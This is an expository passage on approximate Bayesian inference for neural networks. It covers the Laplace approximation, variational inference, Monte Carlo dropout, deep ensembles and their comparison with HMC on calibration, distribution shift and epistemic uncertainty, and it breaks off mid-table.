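Approximating the posterior with a normal distribution takes less computation and requires only a mean and a covariance matrix. For 100 million weights, the matrix has $10^{16}$ entries. At four bytes each, the entries fill 40 petabytes, compared with 0.4 gigabytes for the weights. Inverting the matrix takes on the order of $10^{24}$ operations, or about 32 years at $10^{15}$ operations per second.

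A diagonal matrix keeps one variance per weight, so it fits in another 0.4 gigabytes. It discards about $5 \times 10^{15}$ covariances, which record how a change in one weight can compensate for a change in another. Suppose two weights each have variance 1 and their correlation is −0.99. Their sum has variance 0.02 and their difference has variance 3.98, so the data constrain the sum much more tightly than the difference. A diagonal matrix gives the sum and the difference the same variance, whatever its entries are, so it cannot match both.

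Between these extremes, the Kronecker-factored approximation (KFAC) treats layers as independent and builds each layer's covariance from two small matrices. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the two matrices hold 2 million numbers, while the layer's full covariance matrix would hold $10^{12}$.

### The Laplace approximation and its underfitting

The Laplace approximation starts from an ordinary trained network. One finds the MAP weights, measures how sharply the log posterior curves around them, and uses a normal distribution centred there with the inverse curvature as its covariance. Networks usually call for a simplified curvature matrix,

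$$H = J^\top \Upsilon J + \frac{1}{\tau^2} I$$

where $J$ contains the derivatives of the network's outputs on the training data with respect to its weights, $\Upsilon$ reflects how sensitive the loss is to each output, and $\tau^2$ is the prior variance. The extra cost in training is small. The approximation covers only one mode, and it assumes that the posterior around that mode is symmetrical.

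A simple Laplace approximation often underfits, meaning that networks drawn from the distribution predict badly even on the training data. Duffield and colleagues found that it performed poorly in an experiment with a film-review classifier of 2.7 million parameters.

The cause is the flat directions, along which small changes in the weights leave the training outputs unchanged. $J$ has one row for each output on each training example, so 50,000 images in ten classes can constrain at most 500,000 directions. In a network of 100 million weights, at least 99.5 per cent of directions are therefore flat. In these directions the first term of $H$ is zero and the Laplace variance equals the prior variance. But the surfaces of weights that give the same training outputs are curved, while the normal distribution extends along straight lines.

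A network with two weights and output $w_1 w_2 x$ shows the damage. Suppose the data fix the slope $w_1 w_2$ almost exactly at 1, the trained weights are $(1, 1)$ and the prior variance is 1. The flat direction is the one that raises one weight and lowers the other equally. After a move of length $s$, the slope is

$$\left(1 + \tfrac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{s}{\sqrt{2}}\right) = 1 - \tfrac{s^2}{2}$$

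Under the Laplace approximation, $s$ has variance 1, so the average slope is only 0.5, and a sample two standard deviations out has a slope of −1. The true posterior follows the curve $w_1 w_2 = 1$, where the slope is always the correct value of 1.

The linearised Laplace approximation replaces the network with its tangent at the trained weights:

$$f_w(x) \approx f_{\hat w}(x) + J(x)\,(w - \hat w)$$

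Here $\hat w$ is the trained setting and $J(x)$ contains the derivatives of the output for input $x$. In the example, the slope becomes $w_1 + w_2 - 1$, which stays at 1 along the flat direction. Moving along the same direction may change the linearised output for a new input, and this variation is the epistemic uncertainty. The linearised output has a normal distribution with variance $J(x)\,\Sigma\,J(x)^\top$, where $\Sigma$ is the covariance of the weights, so there is no need to sample weights. Duffield and colleagues found that linearising improved the Laplace approximation on the film reviews but made variational inference worse. They suspect this is because variational inference had fitted its distribution to the original, nonlinear network.

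A recent fix simplifies the distribution further by giving variance 1 to every flat direction and 0 to every other, so samples from the linearised network fit the training data exactly as well as the trained network does. This makes the extreme assumption that the data leave no uncertainty in the directions they constrain. Sampling doesn't require building the covariance matrix. A direction is flat for the whole dataset only if it is flat for every batch, so one can project a random vector onto each batch's flat directions in turn and repeat the cycle until the vector hardly changes. A related algorithm computes the variance of a prediction directly from a compressed summary of the constrained directions. Another fix keeps the nonlinear network and moves the samples along the curved surfaces, which in the example means along $w_1 w_2 = 1$.

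### Is the last layer enough?

One can also treat the earlier layers as fixed and put a posterior only on the weights of the last layer. That layer is linear in the features it receives, so this is close to ordinary Bayesian linear regression. A last layer that turns 1,000 features into scores for ten classes has 10,000 weights, and their full covariance matrix fits in 0.4 gigabytes.

Researchers have often assumed that using only the last layer sacrifices quality. Watson and colleagues (2021) argued that the last layer's features can themselves overfit, and Calvo-Ordoñez and colleagues (2026) object that the method misses uncertainty from earlier layers. Joseph Wilson, van der Heide and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption in *Is the Last Layer Sufficient for Uncertainty Quantification?* by comparing last-layer linearisation with linearisation of the whole network. Their theory covers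 randomly initialised networks whose width grows in proportion to the number of data points, and it measures quality by the marginal likelihood. The whole-network version had an advantage only when data points far outnumbered the units in a layer, and in experiments that advantage disappeared after training. Across regression, classification and language tasks, the last-layer version matched the whole-network version with much less computation.

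This is good evidence that linearising the earlier layers adds little. It doesn't show that either version is close to the true posterior, since both approximate it only near the weights of a single trained network. A last-layer posterior also gives the same uncertainty to all inputs with the same features. If the earlier layers turn a photograph of an unfamiliar animal into the features of a typical cat, the prediction will be as confident as it would be for a typical cat.

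### Mean-field variational inference

The exact posterior is the distribution that minimises the expected negative log-likelihood plus the KL divergence from the prior. Variational inference minimises the same sum, but only over a family of distributions simple enough to compute with. In the mean-field version, each weight has an independent normal distribution with its own mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$.

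Blundell and colleagues' Bayes by Backprop is the standard algorithm. At each step it draws a standard normal number $\varepsilon$ for every weight, sets $w = \mu + \sigma\varepsilon$, computes the loss on a minibatch, and adjusts $\mu$ and $\sigma$ using the gradient. IVON, a newer algorithm, measures the size of an update by how much it changes the distribution. *Prior Choice and the Cold Posterior Effect in Practical Bayesian Neural Networks* (Cheng, Odgers and Fortuin, 2026) describes IVON's updates as similar in form to those of Adam, a common optimiser for ordinary networks.

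Mean-field inference stores two numbers per weight and, according to Gal and Ghahramani, takes longer to converge than ordinary training. To make a prediction, one draws several sets of weights and averages the results. The method leaves out all correlations between weights and every mode but one, and it can misjudge the variance of the predictions. It also works poorly when a network has redundant weights. Kobialka and colleagues cite a finding by Coker and colleagues that the predictions of very wide mean-field networks can fail to reflect the training data, and report that their own sampled networks did not have this problem.

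### Monte Carlo dropout

Gal and Ghahramani's method, Monte Carlo dropout, needs no change to a network trained with dropout. Dropout is normally off after training, but this method leaves it on, runs the same input through the network several times with different units dropped, and averages the outputs. For regression, the predictive variance is the variance of the outputs across these runs plus a constant for noise in the data. The method requires no extra training or storage, and the runs can take place in parallel.

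In the mathematical argument, the randomly thinned network is a variational approximation to a deep Gaussian process, a model that stacks several Gaussian processes. The approximation is restrictive because the weights leaving a unit are either all at their trained values or all at zero, and the engineer usually fixes the probability of each outcome in advance. At a dropout rate of 0.1, every such weight has a standard deviation of 0.3 times its trained value. That proportion stays the same however many examples the network is trained on, whereas an exact posterior would narrow in the directions that the data constrain.

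### Do deep ensembles count as Bayesian?

A deep ensemble consists of several networks of the same design, trained separately from different random starting weights. Its prediction is the unweighted average of theirs. *Flowing with Confidence* (2026) points out that the storage and the computation for training and prediction all grow with the number of networks. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues introduced the method in 2017 without appealing to Bayes' rule, and many researchers regard it as the main non-Bayesian rival to Bayesian methods.

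Wilson and Izmailov disagree, arguing that a good approximation to the posterior average requires only a varied set of good networks, not samples from the posterior. Separately trained networks tend to reach different modes, while a normal approximation describes just one. Hoffmann and Elster (2021), in *Deep Ensembles from a Bayesian Perspective*, formalize this idea by showing that an ensemble replaces the posterior with equal spikes at several local MAP estimates. This approximation has no spread around each spike. Wilson and Izmailov's method, MultiSWAG, adds it by fitting a normal distribution around each ensemble member.

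The members are still not samples from the posterior. *Uncertainty Quantification in Scientific Machine Learning* (2022) notes that they would be for linear models, but not for standard networks. Wild, Ghalebikesabi and colleagues (2023), in *A Rigorous Link between Deep Ensembles and (Variational) Bayesian Methods*, prove that when the loss has separate local minima, each minimum receives a share of the members equal to the probability that a random start leads there. If 70 per cent of starts lead to minimum A and 30 per cent to minimum B, about 70 per cent of the members of a large ensemble will end up at A, even if the posterior gives A only 10 per cent of the probability. Wild and colleagues conclude that the procedure is not Bayesian in any commonly accepted sense.

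Loaiza-Ganem, Villecroze and Wang (2025), in *Deep Ensembles Secretly Perform Empirical Bayes*, reach the opposite conclusion by fitting the prior to the data, a practice known as empirical Bayes. If the form of the prior is unrestricted, any prior that maximizes the marginal likelihood of the data puts all its probability on parameter settings that fit the data as well as possible. These settings have equal likelihoods, so the posterior is identical to the prior. An ensemble of perfectly trained networks is one such distribution, so averaging its predictions gives an exact posterior average. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues see no conflict with Wild and colleagues, who assume a prior fixed in advance.

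The proof is correct, but it gives little reason to trust an ensemble. For the coin that landed heads in all three tosses, the learned prior puts all its probability on a coin that always lands heads, so tails gets probability zero, just as under maximum likelihood. The calibration guarantee also no longer holds, since nobody could believe that the parameters were drawn from a prior built from the same data. Loaiza-Ganem and colleagues themselves acknowledge that such a prior may be too strong, because it makes the inference trivial.

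Adding noise to the training of an ensemble makes its status as an approximation to the posterior much less debatable. Each member is ordinarily trained by gradient steps towards a MAP estimate, which is the SGLD update without its last term, the noise. With that term restored, each training run becomes a chain that targets the posterior itself. Many chains can run in parallel, and their last settings make up the ensemble. Duffield and colleagues and Wild and colleagues both derive this modified ensemble and show that it converges to the posterior under suitable conditions if the chains run long enough.

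Duffield and colleagues add that when the loss is an average over a large dataset, the noise term is very small, so existing ensembles already approximate the posterior in some sense. The approximation may still be poor along flat directions, where only the prior pulls the weights back and even small noise can eventually build up to a wide spread.

Adding noise to an ensemble may make little difference in practice. Wild and colleagues compared ordinary and noisy ensembles on eight small regression datasets, and neither was consistently better. They explain this with an artificial loss that has 2,000 minima. Of 20 simulated members, 16 ended up alone in a minimum, and they landed in nearly the same places with or without noise. The noise moves each member around its own minimum but rarely to another, so the modes are still weighted incorrectly. The minima of real networks may be less isolated,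 since single HMC chains reached parameter settings with quite different predictions, although those chains took tens of thousands of steps per sample.

Wild and colleagues are therefore right about the algorithm, because with a prior fixed in advance, its output depends on the starting weights in a way that no posterior does. Its predictions could still be close to a true posterior average. Wilson and Izmailov care about how close they are, and experiments can check this.

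### Networks that repel each other

Separately trained networks may also duplicate one another. Repulsive methods train them together and push them apart. In one version, which Cheng and colleagues describe, each network $w_i$ follows the update

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \eta\left[\nabla \log p(w_i \mid D) - \nabla \log \rho(w_i)\right]$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\rho$ is the estimated density of the networks in weight space. The first gradient pulls each network towards probable settings, and the second pushes it away from places where others already crowd. Stein variational gradient descent, an older version, also averages the first gradient over neighbouring networks, which can cause problems in high dimensions.

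Distance in weight space is a poor measure of how much networks' predictions differ. Two networks that differ only in the order of their hidden units can be far apart and still make identical predictions. Function-space versions therefore apply the repulsion to the networks' outputs on a set of inputs. They need no more storage or computation at prediction time than an ordinary ensemble, but training has to compare every pair of networks, and a handful of networks still has to represent the whole posterior.

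### How close do the cheap methods come?

Izmailov and colleagues used their HMC samples as a reference. For each less computationally demanding method, they measured the share of CIFAR-10 test images on which its most probable class matched that of HMC. The table lists these results alongside the methods' computational requirements. The storage figures are calculated for a hypothetical network of 100 million four-byte weights to make the methods comparable.

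| Method | Training | Storage (GB) | Network runs per prediction | Agreement with HMC (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single trained network | 1 run | 0.4 | 1 | 85.5 |
| HMC, 720 samples | over 60 million passes | 288 | 720 | 94.0 |
| SGLD, 900 samples | 10,000 passes | 360 | 900 | 91.5 |
| Mean-field, 50 draws | 1 slower run | 0.8 | 50 | 88.8 |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 50 runs | 20 | 50 | 91.5 |
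| Monte Carlo dropout, 50 passes | 1 run | 0.4 | 50 | not tested |
| Linearised Laplace, diagonal | 1 run plus curvature | 0.8 | 1, plus derivatives | not tested |
| Last layer, full covariance | 1 run plus curvature | 0.8 | 1 | not tested |

The HMC figure comes from comparing one chain with the other two, so 94 per cent is roughly the best any method could achieve. The ensemble came as close to HMC as SGLD, which is generally accepted as Bayesian, and closer than mean-field inference. The best of the methods that need less computation than HMC, a sampler with momentum and a cyclical step size, reached 92.7 per cent.

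Two methods can agree on the top class but give different class probabilities. Izmailov and colleagues therefore also measured the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between two sets of class probabilities. The average distance from HMC was 0.115 for the ensemble, 0.110 for SGLD and 0.136 for mean-field inference, compared with 0.074 between HMC chains. They warn against judging true Bayesian neural networks by the performance of mean-field inference or minibatch samplers because of such differences.

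## Does posterior averaging make a network's confidence more reliable?

A classifier's confidence is the probability it gives to its most probable class. Ordinary networks tend to be overconfident on data like their training data. Posterior averaging usually corrects this, though a method that needs much less computation can correct it too. On unfamiliar data, the effect of averaging depends heavily on how one approximates the posterior, and a more accurate approximation can do worse.

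### A correction with one number

Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) reported in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* that as networks got better at choosing the right class, their probabilities became less reliable. They found that network size, normalisation (the rescaling of values between layers) and regularisation (penalties on the weights) strongly affected calibration, but left the reason to future work. The training loss may be part of the reason. After a network has classified every training example correctly, further training can still lower the cross-entropy by enlarging the network's scores, which pushes its confidence towards 1 whether or not its accuracy on new data improves.

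The simplest correction they tried, temperature scaling, was often the most effective. The last layer of a classifier produces a score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities. Temperature scaling first divides every score by the same positive number $T$:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

After training the network as usual, one picks the temperature $T$ that gives the lowest negative log-likelihood (NLL) on held-out examples. For scores of 4, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017 at $T = 1$, and 0.736, 0.164 and 0.100 at $T = 2$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) points out that the correction cannot reduce accuracy, because it never changes the order of the classes.

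Temperature scaling also cannot raise accuracy, and it uses the same temperature for every input. The earlier classifier made ten predictions with confidence 0.9, of which eight were right, and ten with confidence 0.6, of which seven were right. The best temperature for these twenty predictions is 1.42. It lowers the first group's confidence to 0.82, closer to the group's accuracy of 0.8, but it also lowers the second group's to 0.57, further from its accuracy of 0.7. The expected calibration error (ECE) falls only from 0.1 to 0.077. The NLL falls from 0.589 to 0.574, while confidences that matched each group's accuracy would lower it to 0.556.

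Temperature scaling also uses only the scores, so two photographs with the same scores get the same confidence, even if one shows an unknown animal. Posterior averaging can give them different confidences if the parameter settings it averages over give different predictions for that animal.

### Near-exact sampling on familiar images

Izmailov and colleagues used Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) to test how much posterior averaging helps when the samples come from a distribution close to the true posterior. Every method used the same 20-layer network and CIFAR-10 photographs. Training a single network took 500 passes over the data, and training a deep ensemble of 50 networks took 25,000. The HMC chains needed about 2,400 times as much computation as the ensemble. Each sample took roughly an hour, so the full run would take about 12 days with the three chains running in parallel.

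The table gives accuracy on ordinary test images and on CIFAR-10-C, a version of the test set with noise, blur, fog and other corruptions added at five intensities.

| Method | Accuracy, clean (%) | Accuracy, corrupted (%) | Drop (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HMC | 89.6 | 70.9 | 18.7 |
| Stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD) | 89.3 | 78.8 | 10.5 |
| Deep ensemble, 50 networks | 88.5 | 77.0 | 11.5 |
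| Mean-field variational inference | 86.5 | 75.4 | 11.1 |
| Single trained network | 83.4 | 71.0 | 12.4 |

On clean images, HMC was about six percentage points more accurate than the single network and one percentage point more accurate than the ensemble. It also had the best log-likelihood on CIFAR-10, on the harder CIFAR-100 and on film reviews.

Averaging improved calibration, but HMC had no particular advantage. The single network had the worst ECE on every dataset and was strongly overconfident on CIFAR-10. The other methods had similar errors and tended to be slightly underconfident. On CIFAR-10, the ensemble and mean-field inference had the best calibration curves, even though mean-field predictions were the furthest from HMC's among the averaging methods. A rough average was therefore enough to remove the overconfidence on familiar images.

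The individual HMC samples were often overconfident too. On some test images, one sample gave the true class a probability near 1 and the next gave it a probability near 0. Suppose seven of ten samples give a class 0.99 and three give it 0.01. Each sample is nearly certain, but their average is 0.70, which is reasonable if about 70 per cent of such cases belong to the class. Izmailov and colleagues think this also explains why the width of the prior mattered little. A wide prior favours very confident classifiers, but these can contradict one another on difficult images. The prior's shape also mattered little. On the film reviews, a normal prior, a mixture of two normals and a heavier-tailed logistic prior gave ECEs between 0.024 and 0.029 and accuracies between 86.3 and 86.9 per cent.

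The study did not include a network with temperature scaling among its baselines, so it does not show how much of the gain in calibration that correction would have matched with less computation. Temperature scaling could not have matched the gain in accuracy. But the single network was also trained without data augmentation, the usual practice of training on randomly shifted or mirrored copies of the images. Izmailov and colleagues left it out because the copies have no clear interpretation as a likelihood. With the usual techniques, ordinary training would probably have come closer to HMC.

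### Smaller networks and tables of data

HMC is far more practical for small networks. Izmailov and colleagues tested it on five small regression datasets, using a network with one hidden layer of 50 units and 20 random splits of each dataset. HMC usually matched or beat every alternative, often by a wide margin. On the Boston housing data, two approximate methods had slightly lower average errors than HMC but clearly worse log-likelihoods.

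More recent benchmarks by Kobialka and colleagues compared sampling with three methods that need less computation. The tabular tests used networks with three hidden layers of 16 units, about 700 parameters, and three random splits of the data. The image test used CIFAR-10 and a network of 76,106 parameters. The ensembles had ten members and the samplers ran ten chains. The table shows the NLL, which can be negative in regression because a probability density can exceed 1.

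| Dataset | Laplace | Mean-field | Deep ensemble | Sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airfoil | 1.06 | 0.98 | 0.29 | −0.02 |
| Bike sharing | 1.05 | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| Concrete | 1.13 | 1.00 | 0.51 | −0.04 |
| Energy | 1.05 | 0.95 | −1.56 | −1.95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.67 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 0.51 |

Sampling came first on every dataset. Its lead on the airfoil and bike-sharing data is uncertain because the scores varied a lot between splits. On the bike-sharing data, its typical error was also slightly larger than the ensemble's (0.262 against 0.253). On CIFAR-10, its accuracy was 82.7 per cent, compared with 82.2 for the ensemble, but it took 14.4 minutes instead of 11.6.

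The large gap between the two left-hand columns and the rest may partly reflect a poor choice of noise level. In the regression tests, the Laplace and mean-field scores on every dataset are close to what a normal forecast with a standard deviation of about 1 would get. But the typical errors of these methods ranged from 0.07 to 0.48, so their forecasts were probably much too wide.

Kobialka and colleagues also gave the ensemble more computing time. On the airfoil data, running ten sampling chains took as long as training an ensemble of 125 networks. The chains had an NLL of −0.77, compared with −0.03 for the ensemble, and about half the typical error (0.14 against 0.29). On the ionosphere data, a classification task with 351 radar measurements, one chain had an NLL of 0.15, while an ensemble of 8,000 networks had an NLL of 0.29 despite using nearly 1,000 times the computation. The chain was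 also more accurate (94.4 per cent against 91.5), but this is a difference of only two cases in a test set of about 70.

These scores improve with accuracy as well as with reliable confidence. If a normal forecast's width matches its typical error, halving both lowers the NLL by $\ln 2$, or 0.69. The difference on the airfoil data was 0.74, so smaller errors could account for nearly all of it. Sampling clearly gave better forecasts there, but this is weak evidence that its stated uncertainty matched its errors any better.

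### Confidence far from the data

A network of rectified linear units (ReLUs) divides the input space into regions and computes a linear function in each. A straight line extended from any input eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There, every class score changes at a constant rate along the line. The gap between the highest score and the rest normally keeps growing, so the confidence approaches 1 even as the input becomes less like the training data. Temperature scaling only postpones this. At a temperature of 2, the confidence reaches a given level roughly twice as far from the starting input.

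Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, prove that a normal approximation to the posterior removes this problem, and that a cheap one over the last layer is enough. A classifier with one input $x$ and one weight $w$ shows why. It gives class A the probability

$$\sigma(wx) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-wx}}$$

and class B the remainder. Suppose the posterior for $w$ is normal with mean 2 and standard deviation 1. The point estimate, $w = 2$, gives class A a probability of 0.88 at $x = 1$ and 0.999999998 at $x = 10$. But $w$ is negative with posterior probability 0.023, and a negative $w$ turns a large $x$ into strong evidence for class B. The averaged probability of class A therefore approaches 0.977 as $x$ grows and never exceeds it. Going further out increases the average score and its spread in the same proportion, so the extra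 distance eventually adds no confidence. Far from the data, the features that enter the last layer of a ReLU network also grow in proportion to the distance, which is why a posterior over that layer's weights has the same effect.

A limit on confidence does not guarantee calibration. If the posterior standard deviation in the example were 0.5 instead of 1, the limit would be 0.99997, which still allows near certainty about inputs unlike any in the training data. Being "a bit Bayesian" limits how far confidence can grow, and Kristiadi and colleagues' claim that it is a sufficient condition for calibrated uncertainty is true only in that sense.

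Joseph Wilson and colleagues found in experiments that last-layer posteriors often rivalled deep ensembles at measuring uncertainty. They infer that a network's epistemic uncertainty is mainly about how it should use its features, not which features it should have. This inference is hard to reconcile with cases where the earlier layers turn unfamiliar inputs into familiar features.

Izmailov and colleagues also tested whether low confidence identifies unfamiliar images. They mixed CIFAR-10 test images with images from other datasets and measured how often a familiar image got higher confidence than an unfamiliar one, across all possible pairs. Chance would give 0.5. For images from CIFAR-100, HMC scored 0.857 and the ensemble 0.853. For photographs of house numbers, which look quite different from CIFAR-10 images, HMC scored 0.881 and the ensemble 0.853. A specialised detector that measures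 how far an image's features lie from those of the training classes scored 0.882 on CIFAR-100 and 0.991 on the house numbers. Sampling the posterior accurately thus gave a small advantage over an ensemble, but the specialised detector did much better on the house numbers.

### Tests under distribution shift

Many practical failures involve data that have changed in a more ordinary way, as when photographs come from a new camera. Ovadia and colleagues (2019) compared several popular methods under such distribution shift. *Beyond Deep Ensembles*, a larger comparison by Seligmann, Becker and colleagues from 2023, reports that deep ensembles did best in the 2019 study and variational inference did worst. According to *On the Effectiveness of Mode Exploration in Bayesian Model Averaging*, Wilson and Izmailov's explanation is that one network from each of several modes is more useful than the same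 number of networks from a single mode.

Seligmann and colleagues objected that most such tests used small datasets with artificial corruptions. They chose six tasks from WILDS, a collection of datasets in which the shift arises from real use. In one task, a network estimates household wealth in African regions from satellite images and is scored on the worse of its urban and rural results. In the other five, the network starts from weights pretrained on a similar task. The methods tested included variational inference, last-layer Laplace, Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG, which fits a normal distribution to weights saved at intervals during training.

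To distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, Seligmann and colleagues removed the absolute value from the ECE:

$$\mathrm{sECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\bigr)$$

Here $n_b$ of the $n$ predictions fall in group $b$, and a negative result means the model is mostly overconfident. Opposite errors can cancel, which is why the classifier with twenty predictions has a signed error of 0. Seligmann and colleagues report that such cancellation rarely matters in practice, because most of their models erred in the same direction on nearly all predictions.

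Combining several approximate posteriors, each built around a different trained network, generally improved accuracy and calibration by a significant margin, although ensembles did poorly in fine-tuning large language models. This supports the case for covering several modes and the neighbourhood of each. On a seventh dataset, Camelyon17, Seligmann and colleagues found that much of the drop in performance came from batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales values using statistics of the data, rather than from the data itself. Replacing a point estimate with a posterior does not fix this kind of problem.

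They also compared the methods' predictions on CIFAR-10 with those of the HMC samples. The newer approximations around a single mode came closer to HMC than deep ensembles did, and combining several of these approximations came closer still. But HMC itself doesn't cope well with shifted data, so being close to it isn't a clear reason to prefer a method.

### How a better posterior can do worse

Posterior averaging does not make a network's confidence more reliable. In the table of results on clean and corrupted images, Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) loses 18.7 points of accuracy under corruption, more than any other method, and ends up level with a single trained network. At high corruption intensities, the single network is more accurate. HMC's expected calibration error on corrupted images is sometimes lower and sometimes higher than that of the other methods, so averaging over an accurate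 posterior does not reliably protect calibration either.

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, set out to explain this. Covariate shift is a distribution shift in which the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. A noisy photograph of a dog, for example, is still a photograph of a dog. The explanation is easiest to follow with the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset, whose corner pixels are black, with value 0, in every training image:

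1. A weight in the first layer multiplies the value of a corner pixel. Since that value is always 0, the weight has no influence on the training predictions, and so none on the likelihood.
2. If the prior treats this weight as independent of the others, the posterior for it is exactly the prior. The data have said nothing about it.
3. Each sample from the posterior therefore contains a random draw from the prior for every such weight. The MAP estimate, by contrast, sets them all to 0, where a normal prior centred on zero is highest.
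4. At test time, noise makes the corner pixels nonzero. The sampled networks multiply the noise by random weights and pass the result to later layers. The MAP network ignores it.

Suppose 100 corner and border pixels take the value 0.5 and the prior on each weight has standard deviation 1. A hidden unit then receives an extra random input with a standard deviation of 5. If its input would otherwise be 0, the unit outputs 0 in the MAP network but 2.0 on average in the sampled networks, because a ReLU sets negative inputs to 0 and keeps positive ones. Averaging over many samples therefore does not cancel the error. In a model that is linear in its parameters, the random contributions would average to zero and the mean prediction would equal the MAP prediction.

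Pixels that never vary are the simplest case. Suppose two neighbouring pixels always have the same value $x$. Their contribution to a hidden unit is $(w_1 + w_2)x$, so the data constrain the sum of the weights but not their difference. If noise makes the pixels differ by $\delta$, the contribution changes by $(w_1 - w_2)\delta/2$. The MAP estimate makes the two weights equal, so this change is zero. In a posterior sample, the difference between the weights is random, so the noise alters the contribution by a random amount. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues prove the same result for any linear relation that holds exactly across the training inputs. In convolutional networks, the relation must hold across all the small patches that the first layer processes.

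Several experiments support this account:

- In a fully connected network trained on MNIST, the sampled first-layer weights followed the prior almost exactly along directions in which the training images hardly vary. The MAP weights were close to zero there.
- Adding noise along the 50 directions of least variation damaged the sampled network's accuracy but not the MAP network's. Noise along the 50 directions of greatest variation affected both about equally.
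- Across the kinds of corruption, random noise was among the most harmful to the sampled networks. Rotating, shifting or stretching the digits did much less harm, as one would expect, because such changes tend to preserve relations between neighbouring pixels.

Sampling the posterior can make a network much less accurate on corrupted or unfamiliar images. On the most heavily pixelated CIFAR-10 images, the 20-layer network sampled with HMC classified 44 per cent correctly and its MAP counterpart 69 per cent, although the sampled network was more than five points better on clean images. With a small convolutional network on MNIST, adding fog or brightness reduced the accuracy of one sampled posterior to that of random guessing, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90 per cent. The same kind of network, trained on handwritten digits and tested on photographs of house numbers, was nearly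 20 points less accurate with sampling than with a MAP estimate. These experiments used small networks and a single short chain of 100 steps, but the larger HMC study had found the same weakness.

Deep ensembles avoid this problem because each member is a MAP estimate, with its unconstrained weights near zero. Monte Carlo dropout and SWAG also stay close to MAP training. Izmailov and colleagues concluded that good results on corrupted data may indicate a poor approximation to the posterior. But the two are only loosely related. The sampler that agreed best with HMC on clean images scored 76.4 per cent on the corrupted ones, below SGLD's 78.8, which fits this conclusion. However, another sampler, which was no closer to HMC than SGLD was, scored only 73.4.

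None of this contradicts the calibration guarantee, which holds for any input, including one unlike the training data, provided that the true parameters come from the prior. Under an independent normal prior, the brightness of a corner pixel could have a large and unknown effect on which digit an image shows. A forecaster who believed this should become unsure when the corners are bright, but nobody believes it. The data cannot correct this mistaken assumption because no training image has a bright corner, and more images of the same kind would not help. A MAP estimate has the same prior but uses only its peak, which happens to be the sensible value in this case.

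The natural remedy is a better prior. Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues propose one for the first layer that takes its covariance from the training inputs:

$$p(w) = \mathcal{N}(0,\ \alpha\Sigma + \epsilon I)$$

$\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the inputs, $\alpha$ sets the overall scale and $\epsilon$ is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs never vary, the prior variance is only $\epsilon$, so sampled weights stay near zero there. The prior uses the training images but not their labels. It improved accuracy under most shifts and made the sampled networks competitive with deep ensembles, whereas the heavier-tailed priors tested did not solve the problem. It is still only a partial fix, because the sampled network remained worse than the MAP estimate on CIFAR-10 images with altered contrast, and a convolutional network on MNIST needed its own additional prior.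 Inactive units inside the network can also cause the same problem in later layers, where a prior on the first layer does not apply.

### When large networks stop disagreeing

Fellaji and Pennerath (2024) observed in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole* that the measured epistemic uncertainty of Bayesian neural networks collapsed in large models, and sometimes also when there was little training data. It should grow when the data shrink or when a model gains parameters without gaining data, since more parameter settings then fit equally well. They examined how the collapse affects the detection of unfamiliar inputs and regard it as a threat to every application that relies on epistemic uncertainty.

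Kirsch (2024), in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles*, reports having seen the effect in 2021 and suggests that it may occur because a wide network behaves like an ensemble of smaller ones whose outputs it has already averaged. The usual measure of epistemic uncertainty compares only the predictions of whole networks, so it doesn't include disagreement inside a network.

A variation on the two coins shows how this would work. Suppose small networks are equally likely to give heads a probability of 0.99 or 0.01, and let each member of a large ensemble be the average of one or more independent small networks:

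| Small networks per member | Average prediction | Total (bits) | Epistemic (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.07 |

The final prediction and its calibration are the same in every row. Only the split between epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty changes. With ten small networks per member, almost all of the epistemic uncertainty is counted as aleatoric, so a system that looks for high epistemic uncertainty would miss the case.

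Kirsch extracted smaller models from a large one and measured their disagreement, which recovered some of the lost uncertainty. This is consistent with the hypothesis that wide networks are implicit ensembles, but doesn't establish it. Christensen and colleagues found that epistemic uncertainty made up a low share of the total in their largest image classifiers, which is further evidence that it shrinks as models grow, but doesn't show why.

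The collapse is more likely to come from approximating the posterior with a small set of trained networks or simple distributions than from exact Bayesian inference. With suitably scaled priors, the Gaussian process that Neal found in the limit of infinite width can remain very uncertain away from its data. With such approximations, the averaged probability is safer to rely on than the epistemic score, which may reflect the size of the network as much as the gaps in its data.

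## Does posterior averaging reduce overfitting?

Advocates of Bayesian methods also expect them to reduce overfitting, and they give two arguments. The first is that averaging a single model's predictions over all the plausible parameter settings avoids relying on one setting that happens to suit the noise in the data. The second is that choosing between models by their marginal likelihood, the denominator of Bayes' rule, penalizes models that are more flexible than the data require. People often conflate these arguments, but either can hold without the other. Someone can choose a model by its marginal likelihood and then predict with its best-fitting parameters, or average over the parameters of one model without comparing it with another.

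### What averaging adds to a prior

Suppose a forecaster takes one noisy measurement of an unknown quantity and predicts the next. The noise is normal with variance 1, and the quantity has a normal prior centred on zero. Maximum likelihood centres the forecast on the measurement, noise included. The MAP estimate moves the centre towards zero, halfway if the prior variance is also 1. Posterior averaging keeps the MAP centre but widens the forecast.

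The table shows how much higher each method's expected log loss is than that of a forecaster who knows the quantity, averaged over values of the quantity drawn from the prior.

| Measurements | Prior variance | Maximum likelihood | MAP | Posterior averaging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
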